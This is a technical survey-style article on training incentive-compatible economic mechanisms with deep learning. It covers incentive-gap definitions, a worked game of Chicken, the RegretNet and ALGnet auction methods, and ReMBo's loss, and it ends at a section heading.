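# Learning incentive-compatible mechanisms with deep reinforcement learning and testing them with learned deviators

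## Private information, mechanisms and the gain from deviating

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to choose the rules of an interaction when the participants know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay. A navigation app relies on drivers to enter their destinations and cannot make them take the suggested route. The participants, called agents, have their own interests, and some may do better by giving false information or ignoring advice. A mechanism is the rule that turns their reports into an outcome, a payment or a recommended action. It is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting or by disobeying any advice the mechanism gives.

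Economists have traditionally found such rules by proof. Computer scientists now also train them, by representing the mechanism as a neural network and using an algorithm to adjust it until outcomes are good and agents gain little by deviating. When agents act over many steps, that gain is itself hard to calculate, and one approach is to train further networks, called deviators, to look for the most profitable deviation. ReMBo, which Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik presented in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025), trains a mechanism against learned estimates of what each agent could earn by deviating. All this work centres on the incentive gap, the most an agent can gain by deviating. Researchers define it in several ways, which can give different results for the same mechanism.

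### Types, reports and the mediator

An agent's type, written $\theta_i$ for agent $i$, is the private information that determines its rewards, such as a bidder's valuation or a driver's destination. A report is the type the agent claims to have, and a misreport is a false claim. Myerson's (2007) Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a trustworthy mediator who hears each agent's report in confidence and then confidentially tells each agent what to do. Agents may lie to the mediator, which economists call adverse selection, or disobey its advice, which they call moral hazard. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible when honesty and obedience by everyone form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying, disobeying or both while all the others are honest and obedient.

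In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at \$0 or \$80 and a buyer values it at \$100 or \$20, each with probability one half. Call a trader weak if eager to trade (the \$0 seller, the \$100 buyer) and strong otherwise. Suppose the mediator recommends a trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at the price halfway between. A weak seller who tells the truth sells for \$10 to a strong buyer or \$50 to a weak one, an average of \$30. If the seller instead reports \$80, there is no trade with a strong buyer, but a weak one pays \$90, so the average rises to \$45 and the rule rewards lying.

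The plan can be changed so that a weak seller gains nothing by lying. Two weak traders still trade at \$50, but a weak and a strong trader trade only with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the weak one a profit of \$20. A weak seller now expects \$33.33 whether he lies or not. The drawback is a 1 in 12 chance that the mediator blocks a trade both sides would have wanted.

The revelation principle states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also an outcome of some mechanism that simply asks agents for their types and makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium. Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007). In the proof, the mediator lies and disobeys on each agent's behalf, so no agent has a reason to add lies of their own.

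### Games that unfold over time

A sale ends in one step, but drivers on a road choose repeatedly, and each choice changes what the others face next. Guresti and colleagues model this as a Bayesian stochastic game. At every moment the environment is in some state $s$, such as the positions of all the cars. Each of $n$ agents picks an action $a_i$, and the state and the full list of actions $a$ determine the probability $\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a;\theta_i)$, which depends on its own type $\theta_i$. Everyone knows the form of the rewards and the probability distribution of each agent's type, but only agent $i$ knows $\theta_i$.

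A policy $\pi_i$ is a complete plan of action: it names an action for every state. If all agents follow the policies $\pi$ up to a time horizon $H$, agent $i$'s utility is its expected total reward,

$$U_i(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t;\theta_i)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Social welfare is the sum of these utilities over all agents.

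The mechanism in this setting is a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes everyone's reported types once, before play begins, and returns a policy for each agent. The designer does not intervene after that. Guresti and colleagues allow no payments and restrict the recommended policies to deterministic ones that depend only on the current state. They also make all recommendations public, so that the mechanism's incentives do not depend on secrecy.

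How good is a policy? Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour from trial and reward, supplies the tools for answering. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, is the game above with a single agent. The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under a given policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows the policy. For the best possible policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation,

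$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the middle cell, stepping right gives $V=0.8\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 0.9\cdot V$, so $V=0.976$. Although $V$ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution, because discounting shrinks any error each time one applies the equation. The left cell has a value of 0.857. Stepping left from the middle and then acting optimally has an action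 value of 0.79, so a single step in the wrong direction lowers the value by about 0.18.

Someone who knows all the transition probabilities can solve the Bellman equation directly. Reinforcement learning instead works from sampled transitions, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, so it can be used where a simulator exists but a full description of the environment does not. After seeing that action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to $s'$, the algorithm uses its current estimates to compute the Bellman target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards it. Practitioners call a neural network that estimates $Q$ or $V$ a critic.

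These single-agent tools carry over to deviations because, when the policies of all the other agents are frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the others are part of the environment. Its optimal policy in that process is its best response. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this equivalence is exact for frozen opponents but fails while the opponents are still learning, which is a standing difficulty for any method that trains a mechanism and its deviators together. The incentive gap is what the agent earns from its best lie followed by its best response, minus what it earns from being honest and obedient. Both values depend on the agent's type because its rewards do.

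### Defining the incentive gap

The most demanding standard is strategyproofness, under which truthful reporting is best for every agent whatever the others report. The textbook example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 gains 3 by bidding 10, the same 3 by bidding 12, and nothing by bidding 5. A bidder who values it at 5 loses 2 by bidding 8 against the same rival bid. Bidders' own bids affect whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so they gain nothing by bidding below their value.

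Strategyproofness is usually out of reach for a mechanism that gives advice. Whether a driver should take the suggested lane depends on whether the other drivers take theirs. The natural requirement is the weaker one of equilibrium: honesty and obedience should be best for each agent provided that the others are honest and obedient. Guresti and colleagues put a tolerance $\epsilon$ on it. Their Definition 2 calls a mechanism $\epsilon$-Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if, for every agent $i$,

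$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'_i\in\Pi_i,\;\theta'_i\in\Theta_i} U_i\big(\pi'_i,\mathcal{M}_{-i}(\theta'_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

The subscript $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. Inside the brackets, agent $i$ reports $\theta'_i$ instead of its true type and plays any policy $\pi'_i$, while the others follow the advice the mechanism gives them based on that report. The formula takes agent $i$'s utility from this deviation, subtracts its utility from reporting truthfully and following the advice, and averages the difference over all combinations of types. The result is never negative, because the agent can always report truthfully and follow the advice. The smallest $\epsilon$ that satisfies the condition for an agent is that agent's incentive gap.

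Agents must also want to take part. Individual rationality is the condition that no agent gains by staying out, and stating it requires saying what happens when someone does. Guresti and colleagues extend the mechanism with a second part, $\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}$, which advises the remaining $n-1$ agents on the basis of their reports alone. A mechanism is $\epsilon$-individually rational, in their Definition 1, if for every agent

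$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'_i\in\Pi_i} U_i\big(\pi'_i,\mathcal{M}^{n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta),\theta_i\big)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

An agent that stays out of the mechanism does not reveal its type and plays a best response to whatever the mechanism tells the others to do. Its average gain from staying out can be negative, in which case taking part is better on average.

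### What the deviator knows, and what the average hides

The position of the maximum in Definition 2 is easy to overlook. It stands inside the expectation over everyone's types, so the formula lets the deviator pick a separate lie and a separate policy for every combination of types, as though it knew the others' private information before reporting. Real agents seldom do. The standard definition, which Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, write out in the tradition of Myerson's early papers, has the agent choose its deviation knowing only its own type and average over the types the others might have. Since an agent with more information can always copy the choice it would have made with less, Definition 2 gives a number at least as large:

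$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\max_d\, g_i(d,\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\big[\max_d\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\, g_i(d,\theta)\big],$$

where $g_i(d,\theta)$ is the gain from deviation $d$ at types $\theta$. A small gap by Definition 2 is therefore good news under the standard definition too. A large one need not be bad news.

*Games and Meta-Games* (2015), a work on pricing rules for auctions of bundled goods, compares four such measures, which differ in what the deviator knows when it chooses its lie. Myerson's two trading plans show how widely the results can vary. The dollar figures below are for the seller and are calculated from Myerson's numbers.

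| Measure | What the deviator knows when it chooses | Split-the-difference plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante deviation incentive | Not even its own type | \$7.50 | \$0 |
| Ex-interim deviation incentive | Its own type | \$7.50 | \$0 |
| Expected ex-post regret | Everyone's types | \$10.00 | \$4.17 |
| Worst-case ex-post regret | Everyone's types, at the worst combination | \$40.00 | \$16.67 |

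The repaired plan is incentive compatible by the standard definition but has a gap of \$4.17 by the formula that matches Definition 2. The gap arises because, as Myerson explains in a footnote, a weak seller who found out that the buyer was weak would pretend to be strong and earn $\tfrac56\cdot 80=66.67$ dollars instead of the 50 from honesty. *Games and Meta-Games* treats the ex-interim version as the one economists would want and full information as unrealistic in most markets, but notes that assuming full information makes computation easier. Each combination of types is then a separate maximisation, whereas the ex-interim version needs an average over the others' types inside every maximisation. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) shows how to use samples of types to bound the weakest of the four versions, in which a single misreport has to pay off on average over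 all of an agent's own types.

Although the position of the maximum makes Definition 2 strict, averaging over the agent's own types makes it lenient. Because the gains inside the brackets are never negative, a gap of $\epsilon$ guarantees only that a type of probability $p$ gains at most $\epsilon/p$. If the gap is 0.05, a type that occurs once in a hundred games could still gain 5 each time by lying, which would give agents of that type a strong incentive to do so. The standard definition rules this out by applying its inequality to each type separately. A gap of exactly zero also rules it out, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive probability is zero, but trained mechanisms rarely reach exactly zero.

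Reporting the worst case instead of the average also has a drawback. *Games and Meta-Games* argues that when large gains are rare but unavoidable, the worst case describes only those rare cases and stops the designer from working on typical ones. For a learned mechanism, it seems sensible to want both numbers, or at least the gain broken down by type.

### Lying and disobeying together

Definition 2 maximises over the lie and the policy jointly because separate checks for lying and disobeying would miss an agent who does both. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, call this a double deviation and study it in games where each player's best action is linear in its type, as when firms set prices. A firm of type $\theta_i$ that reports $\hat\theta_i$ receives a recommendation suited to $\hat\theta_i$, and its best action differs from that recommendation by $\phi(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)$,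 where $\phi$ measures how strongly type shifts the best action. A firm that lies therefore always earns more by disobeying the recommendation than by obeying it. *The Capacity Cost of Informational Screening* (2026) applies the same joint test to an advisor who can neither pay agents nor compel them. The test can be severe. For price-setting firms with private costs, Dai and Merotto prove that the only outcome that passes is the one the firms would reach without communicating.

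Guresti and colleagues test their method on a version of Chicken that shows the effect and is small enough to work through by hand. Two drivers head for each other, and each chooses to swerve ("Chicken") or drive on ("Dare"). Each player is either risk-averse (RA) or risk-taking (RT), and a player's payoff depends on its own type and on both players' actions.

| Own action, other's action | RA player earns | RT player earns |
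|---|---|---|
| Chicken, Chicken | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken, Dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare, Chicken | 3 | 3 |
| Dare, Dare | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs come from the paper's appendix, where two RA players face the classic game of Chicken. In the main text, the players in that game are RT, so the labels there appear to be swapped. The calculations below use the published payoffs for a single round and are not results that Guresti and colleagues report. The repeated game has no state to react to, so a permitted deterministic policy always plays the same action, and the same figures hold for each round.

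An RT player does better by playing Dare, whatever the other player does. An RA player wants to do the opposite of its opponent. Suppose each player's type is drawn independently, with both types equally likely, and consider the following rule.

| Reported types (player 1, player 2) | Recommended actions | Payoffs if both are honest and obey |
|---|---|---|
| RA, RA | Chicken, Dare | 1, 3 |
| RA, RT | Chicken, Dare | 1, 3 |
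| RT, RA | Dare, Chicken | 3, 1 |
| RT, RT | Dare, Dare | 1, 1 |

When both players report honestly, neither gains by disobeying, so checking obedience alone finds a gap of zero. An RA player 1 who reports honestly earns 1 against either opponent. If it claims to be risk-taking and then obeys, it plays Dare. It earns 3 against an RA opponent, who has been told to swerve, and 0 against an RT opponent, who also dares, for an average of 1.5. If, instead of obeying after the lie, it looks at what the mechanism told player 2, it can dare against an opponent who will swerve and swerve against one who will dare. It then earns 3 or 1, for an average of 2. The gain over honesty is therefore 0.5 from lying alone and 1 from lying and then best-responding.

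The last step works only because recommendations are public. After the lie, player 1's own advice is Dare in both cases, so it reveals nothing about the opponent. Under Myerson's confidential mediator, the liar would get 1.5 whichever action it chose. Definition 2 puts player 1's gap at 0.5, because player 1 gains 2 when both players are RA, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise. The gap would be the same here if disobedience were ruled out, since a deviator who already knows that its opponent is risk-taking has no reason to lie. Combining a lie with disobedience matters in this game for players who must report before they know whom they face, which is the realistic case.

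The same rule shows how an average can make a mechanism look better than it is. If one player in ten is risk-averse, both players are risk-averse in one game in a hundred, and player 1's average gap falls from 0.5 to 0.02. But a risk-averse player 1 who meets another risk-averse player still gains 2 by lying, where the best possible payoff is 3.

Staying out, by contrast, gains a player nothing if the mechanism tells the remaining player to dare. The outsider's best reply then earns 1, whatever its type, and the rule gives every honest player at least 1. This deterrent relies on a threat that the remaining player might regret carrying out, because an RA player who dares against an RT outsider earns 0 and would have earned 1 by swerving. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that participants may lack an incentive to carry out the punishment, and reply that policies already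 fixed in code are hard to change mid-game.

No deterministic rule has a zero gap under Definition 2. A zero gap requires that no player can gain by deviating at any of the four combinations of types, so the recommended actions must always be best responses to each other. An RT player's best response is always Dare, and an RA player's best response to Dare is Chicken. The rule must therefore recommend Dare to every RT player and Chicken to an RA player facing one. When both players are RA, the only pairs of mutual best responses are (Chicken, Dare) and (Dare, Chicken), so one player must play Chicken and earn 1. If that player had claimed to be RT, the rule would have told the other to play Chicken, and the player could have earned 3 by daring. Lying therefore gains that player 2, so the gap cannot be zero.

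The gap can be smaller than 0.5. Suppose the mechanism tells every RA player to swerve and every RT player to dare, whoever the opponent is. Total welfare still averages 3.5. A player now gains from deviating only when both players are RA, since daring against a swerving opponent earns 3 instead of 2, so each player's gap is 0.25. No deterministic rule does better when the types are equally likely, because the payoffs are whole numbers, any gain is at least 1, and each combination of types has probability one quarter. If the recommendations were confidential, the same rule would have no gap by the standard definition, because an RA player who cannot tell which opponent it faces expects 1.5 from either action. A measured gap of 0.25 per round is therefore the best a deterministic mechanism can achieve in this game, and it does not indicate that the training failed.

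## One-shot auctions: searching for or learning the best misreport

Finding the incentive gap in Chicken is quick because each player has only two types and two actions. But a bidder in a ten-item auction has ten private values, each any number in a range, and can lie about all of them at once. Computer scientists first trained neural mechanisms against such lies in one-shot auctions, where bidders bid once and the auction ends after assigning the items and charging for them. ReMBo extends this work to games with many steps.

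Research on learned auctions began with the goal of maximizing revenue. Myerson showed in 1981 how to sell a single item for the most money without giving bidders a reason to lie, but nobody has a general solution even for two bidders and two items. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2020; first version 2017) proposed training a neural network to act as the auction. The older computational method, linear programming, needs a separate constraint for every possible lie. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, the linear program had about four million constraints and took 69 hours to solve. Training a network for the same setting took just over nine hours.

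### RegretNet

The resulting system, RegretNet, has two networks that both read the full table of bids. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item. The probabilities for an item can sum to less than 1, and the seller keeps the item with the remaining probability. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder pays that fraction of its reported value for its expected allocation. An honest bidder therefore never expects to pay more than its allocation is worth to it, so individual rationality holds by construction.

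Incentive compatibility does not, and training has to bring it about. Let $v$ be the list of all bidders' true values, $w$ the weights of the networks, and $u_i^w(v_i;b)$ bidder $i$'s utility when the bids are $b$, which is the value of what it receives minus what it pays. The expected regret of bidder $i$ is

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(w)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{v'_i}\,u_i^w\big(v_i;(v'_i,v_{-i})\big)-u_i^w(v_i;v)\Big].$$

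As in Definition 2, the maximum is inside the expectation, but there is no policy to maximise over, because the auction carries out its own decision and gives the bidder no instructions to disobey. If the regret is zero for every bidder, the auction is strategyproof, except perhaps at combinations of values with probability zero.

The designer wants the most revenue subject to zero regret. Gradient training cannot easily impose such a constraint directly, so Dütting and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraint with a penalty and keeps raising the penalty while the violation persists. On $L$ sampled sets of values, the loss is

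$$\mathcal{C}_\rho(w;\lambda)=-\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i p_i^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w)^2 .$$

The first term is the revenue from honest bids with a minus sign in front. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ acts as a price per unit of bidder $i$'s regret, the last term adds an extra charge for large regret, and the hats mark estimates from the sample. Training then alternates between the bidders' side and the auction's:

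1. Take a batch of 128 sets of values and give every bidder in each set a trial misreport.
2. Hold the auction fixed and improve each misreport by 25 steps of gradient ascent, $v'_i\leftarrow v'_i+\gamma\,\nabla_{v'_i}u_i^w(v_i;(v'_i,v_{-i}))$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
3. Hold the misreports fixed and move the auction's weights one step down the gradient of the loss.
4. After every 100 batches, raise each multiplier by $\rho$ times that bidder's current regret.

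The algorithm stores the misreports and starts from them the next time it processes the same batch. For the final test, Dütting and colleagues search harder, with 1,000 random starting bids and 2,000 steps from each. The search can still miss the best misreport, so it gives only a lower bound on regret. This is one reason other researchers have developed methods to certify an auction instead.

The optimal strategyproof auction for one bidder and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1 is known exactly, and it earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554 with a measured regret below 0.001. Since no strategyproof auction can average more than 0.550, the extra 0.004 probably comes from sampling error or the remaining regret.

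### One training step by hand

A small example, which is an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows what the loop does. There is one item and one bidder, whose value $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The auction hands over the item with probability equal to the bid $b$, which is also the chance of beating a single rival whose bid is uniform. The rule is first-price, so a winning bidder pays its own bid. In RegretNet's terms, the payment fraction is 1. The bidder's utility and its gradient are

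$$u(b)=b\,(v-b),\qquad \frac{du}{db}=v-2b .$$

At the honest bid $b=v$ the gradient is $-v$, so the bidder gains by bidding less. Utility peaks at $b=v/2$, where it equals $v^2/4$. Bidding honestly earns the bidder nothing, because it pays exactly what the item is worth to it, so the regret at value $v$ is also $v^2/4$. The average regret over all values is $1/12$, or about 0.083.

RegretNet does not have this formula for the best bid, so it searches by gradient ascent. For $v=0.8$, starting from the honest bid with a step size of 0.1, the search moves the bid to 0.72, then 0.656, and reaches 0.4015 after 25 steps, close to the optimum of 0.4. After only five steps, the bid is 0.53 and the measured regret is 0.143 instead of the true 0.160, so stopping early makes the auction look more truthful than it is.

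Now the auction moves. Let $\alpha$ be the payment fraction, so that the expected payment is $\alpha b^2$ and revenue from honest bids averages $\alpha/3$. An honest bidder bids twice as much as one who bids $v/2$, and so pays four times as much. Reducing $\alpha$ by 0.01 saves the honest bidder $0.01v^2$ but saves the liar only $0.0025v^2$, which makes lying less attractive. On average, regret changes at a rate of $1/4$ per unit of $\alpha$, and the slope of the loss at $\alpha=1$ is

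$$\frac{d\,\mathcal{C}_\rho}{d\alpha}=-\frac13+\frac{\lambda}{4}+\frac{\rho}{48}.$$

The revenue term pushes the payment up, and the regret terms push it down. With $\rho=1$, the regret terms outweigh the revenue term once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, and training then lowers the payment.

At $\alpha=1/2$ the regret is zero, because the bidder's utility $bv-b^2/2$ is highest at $b=v$. Average revenue is $1/6$. The figure of $1/3$ for the first-price rule assumed honest bids, but a bidder does best under that rule by bidding $v/2$. She then pays $1/12$ on average, so the truthful rule earns twice as much. The full RegretNet can earn more because it can also change the allocation. For example, a fixed price of $1/2$ is also strategyproof and earns $1/4$.

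The example also suggests why trained auctions tend to have a little regret left. Near $\alpha=1/2$, a small increase in $\alpha$ raises revenue in proportion to the increase, but raises regret only in proportion to its square. Some overcharging therefore improves the training objective at any finite penalty. Without the quadratic term, training settles at $\alpha\approx0.56$ with a regret of 0.002 when $\lambda=5$, and at about 0.505 with a regret of 0.00002 when $\lambda=50$.

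### ALGnet: a network that outputs the lies

RegretNet's inner search takes a lot of computation. Every update of the auction requires 25 search steps for every bidder in every set of values, and the solution for one set is not reused for a nearly identical one. In *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) replace the search with a second neural network, the misreporter, which takes the true values and outputs a misreport for each bidder. It is trained to maximize the total utility that bidders obtain from these misreports. They call the system ALGnet.

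Amortisation replaces many separate optimisations with one network that predicts their answers. In the first-price example, the misreporter would only have to learn the function $b=v/2$ to output the best misreport for any value immediately. This saves less computation than the example suggests, because ALGnet updates the misreporter several times for each update of the auction. ICLR Blog Track's *Auction Learning as a Two Player Game* notes that training therefore still has a computationally intensive inner loop.

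Amortisation also brings a new risk that the misreporter falls behind the auction, because one network must supply good lies for all values and the best lies change whenever the auction does. In the example, the best bid at payment fraction $\alpha$ is $v/(2\alpha)$. Suppose the misreporter has learned to bid $v/2$ and keeps doing so as $\alpha$ falls. Once $\alpha$ drops below $2/3$, bidding $v/2$ earns less than bidding truthfully, so the misreporter produces no profitable lie. At $\alpha=2/3$ the true regret still averages 0.014, and revenue appears a third higher than under the truthful rule. Training would not push the payment any lower. Frequent misreporter updates reduce this danger. Rahme and colleagues also restart the misreporter from random weights at intervals early in training, which they found speeds up learning.

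ALGnet differs from RegretNet in its loss as well. RegretNet's penalty schedule has five settings, and results depend heavily on them. When Rahme and colleagues trained RegretNet for one bidder and two items with the schedule intended for five bidders and ten items, revenue was 0.332 instead of 0.552, and regret was 0.018 instead of 0.0001. Their own loss has no schedule:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R}\big)+R,$$

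where $P$ is total expected revenue and $R$ is the misreporter's estimate of total regret. The formula comes from a theorem about auctions with one bidder, which states that a designer can convert any auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$ into a strategyproof one with revenue $(\sqrt P-\sqrt R)^2$. Revenue of 1.00 with regret of 0.01 converts to 0.81, while revenue of 1.01 with regret of 0.02 converts to only 0.75, so the first auction is better. Whether the theorem holds for several bidders under strategyproofness is an open problem, which leaves the loss as a well-motivated rule of thumb in the cases that matter most. The final $R$ has no such justification; Rahme and colleagues added it because it made training faster.

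With five bidders and ten items, ALGnet earned revenue of 6.781 with a regret of 0.0039, while RegretNet earned 6.778 with a regret below 0.005. ALGnet's advantage is therefore easier training rather than higher revenue, as Rahme and colleagues expected.

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the inner search but handles the schedule differently. The designer sets a regret budget as a share of revenue, and the algorithm raises the multiplier when estimated regret exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. The experiments also show that a short search can underestimate regret. Validation used 1,000 search steps, compared with 50 in training, and found more regret in 26 of 30 comparisons. One RegretNet that appeared to be within its budget in training exceeded it by a factor of 3.7 in validation.

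### Why the game is not zero-sum

Rahme and colleagues describe training as a game between the auction network and the misreporter. They compare it to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and another classifies images as real or fake. In a standard GAN, one network gains what the other loses. ALGnet's game is different because revenue appears only in the auction network's loss. A change to the auction that raises revenue and leaves regret the same therefore benefits the auction network without affecting the misreporter's loss.

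ICLR Blog Track warns that games of this kind are harder to handle than zero-sum ones, but here the difference is mostly in how the losses are written. The auction network's loss includes revenue from honest bids, which the misreporter cannot affect, so adding that revenue to the misreporter's loss would not change its best misreports. For a fixed auction, the misreports that maximise regret also maximise the auction network's loss. The harder problem is that both networks have many local optima, so neither is sure to find its best response, even if the game is treated as zero-sum.

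### Later misreport searches

ALGnet uses the same misreporter weights for every bidder, which suits its assumption that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. *Enhancing the Misreport Network for Optimal Auction Design* instead trains a separate misreport network for each bidder. These networks detected up to 70% more regret than the shared misreporter, and the approach was especially effective when bidders differed. Tests without learned misreporters can also underestimate regret. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, re-measured RegretNet, ALGnet and two later designs and found much higher regret than the standard tests report.

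RegretNet's basic method is still in use, and *MIRT* (2026) describes a wide literature that builds on it. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, apply it to auctions in which bidders value bundles of items, such as a landing slot and a matching take-off slot. Before each update of the auction, gradient ascent searches for profitable misreports, much as RegretNet did in 2017. On a simpler benchmark with two bidders and two separate items, their best network earned revenue of 1.111, against 0.878 for RegretNet, but its regret was also higher, at about 0.008 against 0.001. Pham and colleagues caution that unusually high revenue can partly reflect errors in the misreport search, and that more starting points or steps could reveal larger gains from lying.

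An auction can also be designed without requiring truthful bids. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) computes the equilibrium bids of self-interested bidders and trains the auction on those bids. RegretNet avoids this calculation by sampling true values and penalising any incentive to misreport them.

### What does not carry over to games over time

A bidder's utility in an auction is given by a formula, the value of the items received minus the payment. Both terms depend smoothly on the bids and the network's weights, so a computer can calculate exact gradients. The designer has no such formula for a driver's utility in a stochastic game, only a simulator that produces sample journeys. The training algorithm therefore has to estimate utilities with critics, and any error in a critic becomes an error in the measured incentive gap.

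The space of deviations is also much larger in a dynamic game. A lie about ten items is a list of ten numbers, whereas a deviator in a dynamic game chooses both a false type and a policy. Even with ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies for each lie. Finding the best policy takes a full run of reinforcement learning, which Guresti and colleagues consider impractical to repeat every time the mechanism changes.

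Gradient ascent also relies on small changes, such as moving a bid from 0.80 to 0.72. A driver's choice of lane and a recommendation to play Dare or Chicken are discrete, so they can't change slightly. With discrete actions, a small change in the mechanism's weights usually leaves its advice unchanged and occasionally switches it outright, so the gradient gives no useful direction. Guresti and colleagues have to use a smooth approximation during training instead.

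Finally, an auction can charge money. In the first-price example, training removed the incentive to lie by lowering the payment. ReMBo has no payments, so it can make lying less attractive only by changing its advice.

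## Training a mechanism and deviation policies together in a dynamic game

ReMBo's designer acts only once, before play begins, so the advice has to cover every situation that could arise. Guresti and colleagues point out that earlier mediators for games with several moves gave advice one step at a time and could withhold it for situations that never arose.

The recommended policies are also stationary, so they don't depend on how play reached the current state. Guresti and colleagues chose stationary policies because stochastic games always have an equilibrium in them, and because agents then need no record of past moves. But that equilibrium may require agents to randomise, and ReMBo's policies are deterministic. They argue that deterministic policies are simpler to implement and, according to several theoretical results, lose little in games with many players. But Chicken has only two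 players, and no deterministic rule has a zero gap in it.

Players in a repeated game can deter deviations by threatening to retaliate later, but players with stationary policies can retaliate only if the state records the deviation. In ReMBo, the designer therefore usually cannot punish an agent who reports and then disobeys the advice, so agents must have a reason to follow it even without the threat of punishment. The designer can punish an agent who does not report, because it knows who has reported before it publishes any advice and can give the others different policies.

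### From constraints to a training loss

Write $G_i^{IC}(\mathcal{M})$ for agent $i$'s incentive gap, the left-hand side of Definition 2, and $G_i^{IR}(\mathcal{M})$ for its average gain from staying out, the left-hand side of Definition 1. The designer wants the most welfare that two tolerances allow:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_i U_i(\mathcal{M}(\theta),\theta_i)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i^{IC}(\mathcal{M})\le\epsilon_1,\quad G_i^{IR}(\mathcal{M})\le\epsilon_2\quad\text{for all } i .$$

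If a mechanism solves this problem, then taking part, reporting honestly and obeying form an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than the larger of the two tolerances on average. The drawback is that the designer has to choose the tolerances in advance, without knowing which ones are achievable when there are no payments. Guresti and colleagues therefore move the constraints into the objective, a step known as Lagrangian relaxation:

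$$\max_{\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_i U_i(\mathcal{M}(\theta),\theta_i)\Big]-\lambda_1\sum_i G_i^{IC}(\mathcal{M})-\lambda_2\sum_i G_i^{IR}(\mathcal{M}).$$

RegretNet keeps raising its multipliers while regret persists. Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ stay fixed, so the size of the gap depends on the chosen weights and is not guaranteed to fall below a particular level.

ReMBo represents the mechanism as a network that takes the current state and the reported types and outputs a recommended action for each agent. A network that had to output actions for every state at once would be unwieldy. Because the types are an input, a single network gives an ordinary stationary policy for each combination of reports. In a game with 30 drivers and two possible destinations each, there are more than a billion combinations, so the network has to generalise from those used in training.

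Treating the mechanism as a policy also means that reinforcement learning can evaluate it. An agent's utility is the value $V_i$ of the starting state, averaged over the distribution $\rho$ from which the simulator draws that state. Maximising welfare is then a standard learning problem in which the reward is the sum of all agents' rewards. The full training problem is

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\alpha_0\,\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}_{IC}+\alpha_2\,\mathcal{L}_{IR}\big].$$

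The first loss penalizes low welfare, the second penalizes gains from lying or disobeying, and the third penalizes gains from staying out. The symbol $\phi$ stands for all the mechanism's network parameters, including those of a second network for the case where one agent stays out. In the experiments, $\alpha_0$ is 1, while $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are 20, 50 or 100. If $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is minus the welfare and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both 50, an extra unit of welfare lowers the total loss only if it adds less than 0.02 to the sum of the two incentive losses.

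### The networks

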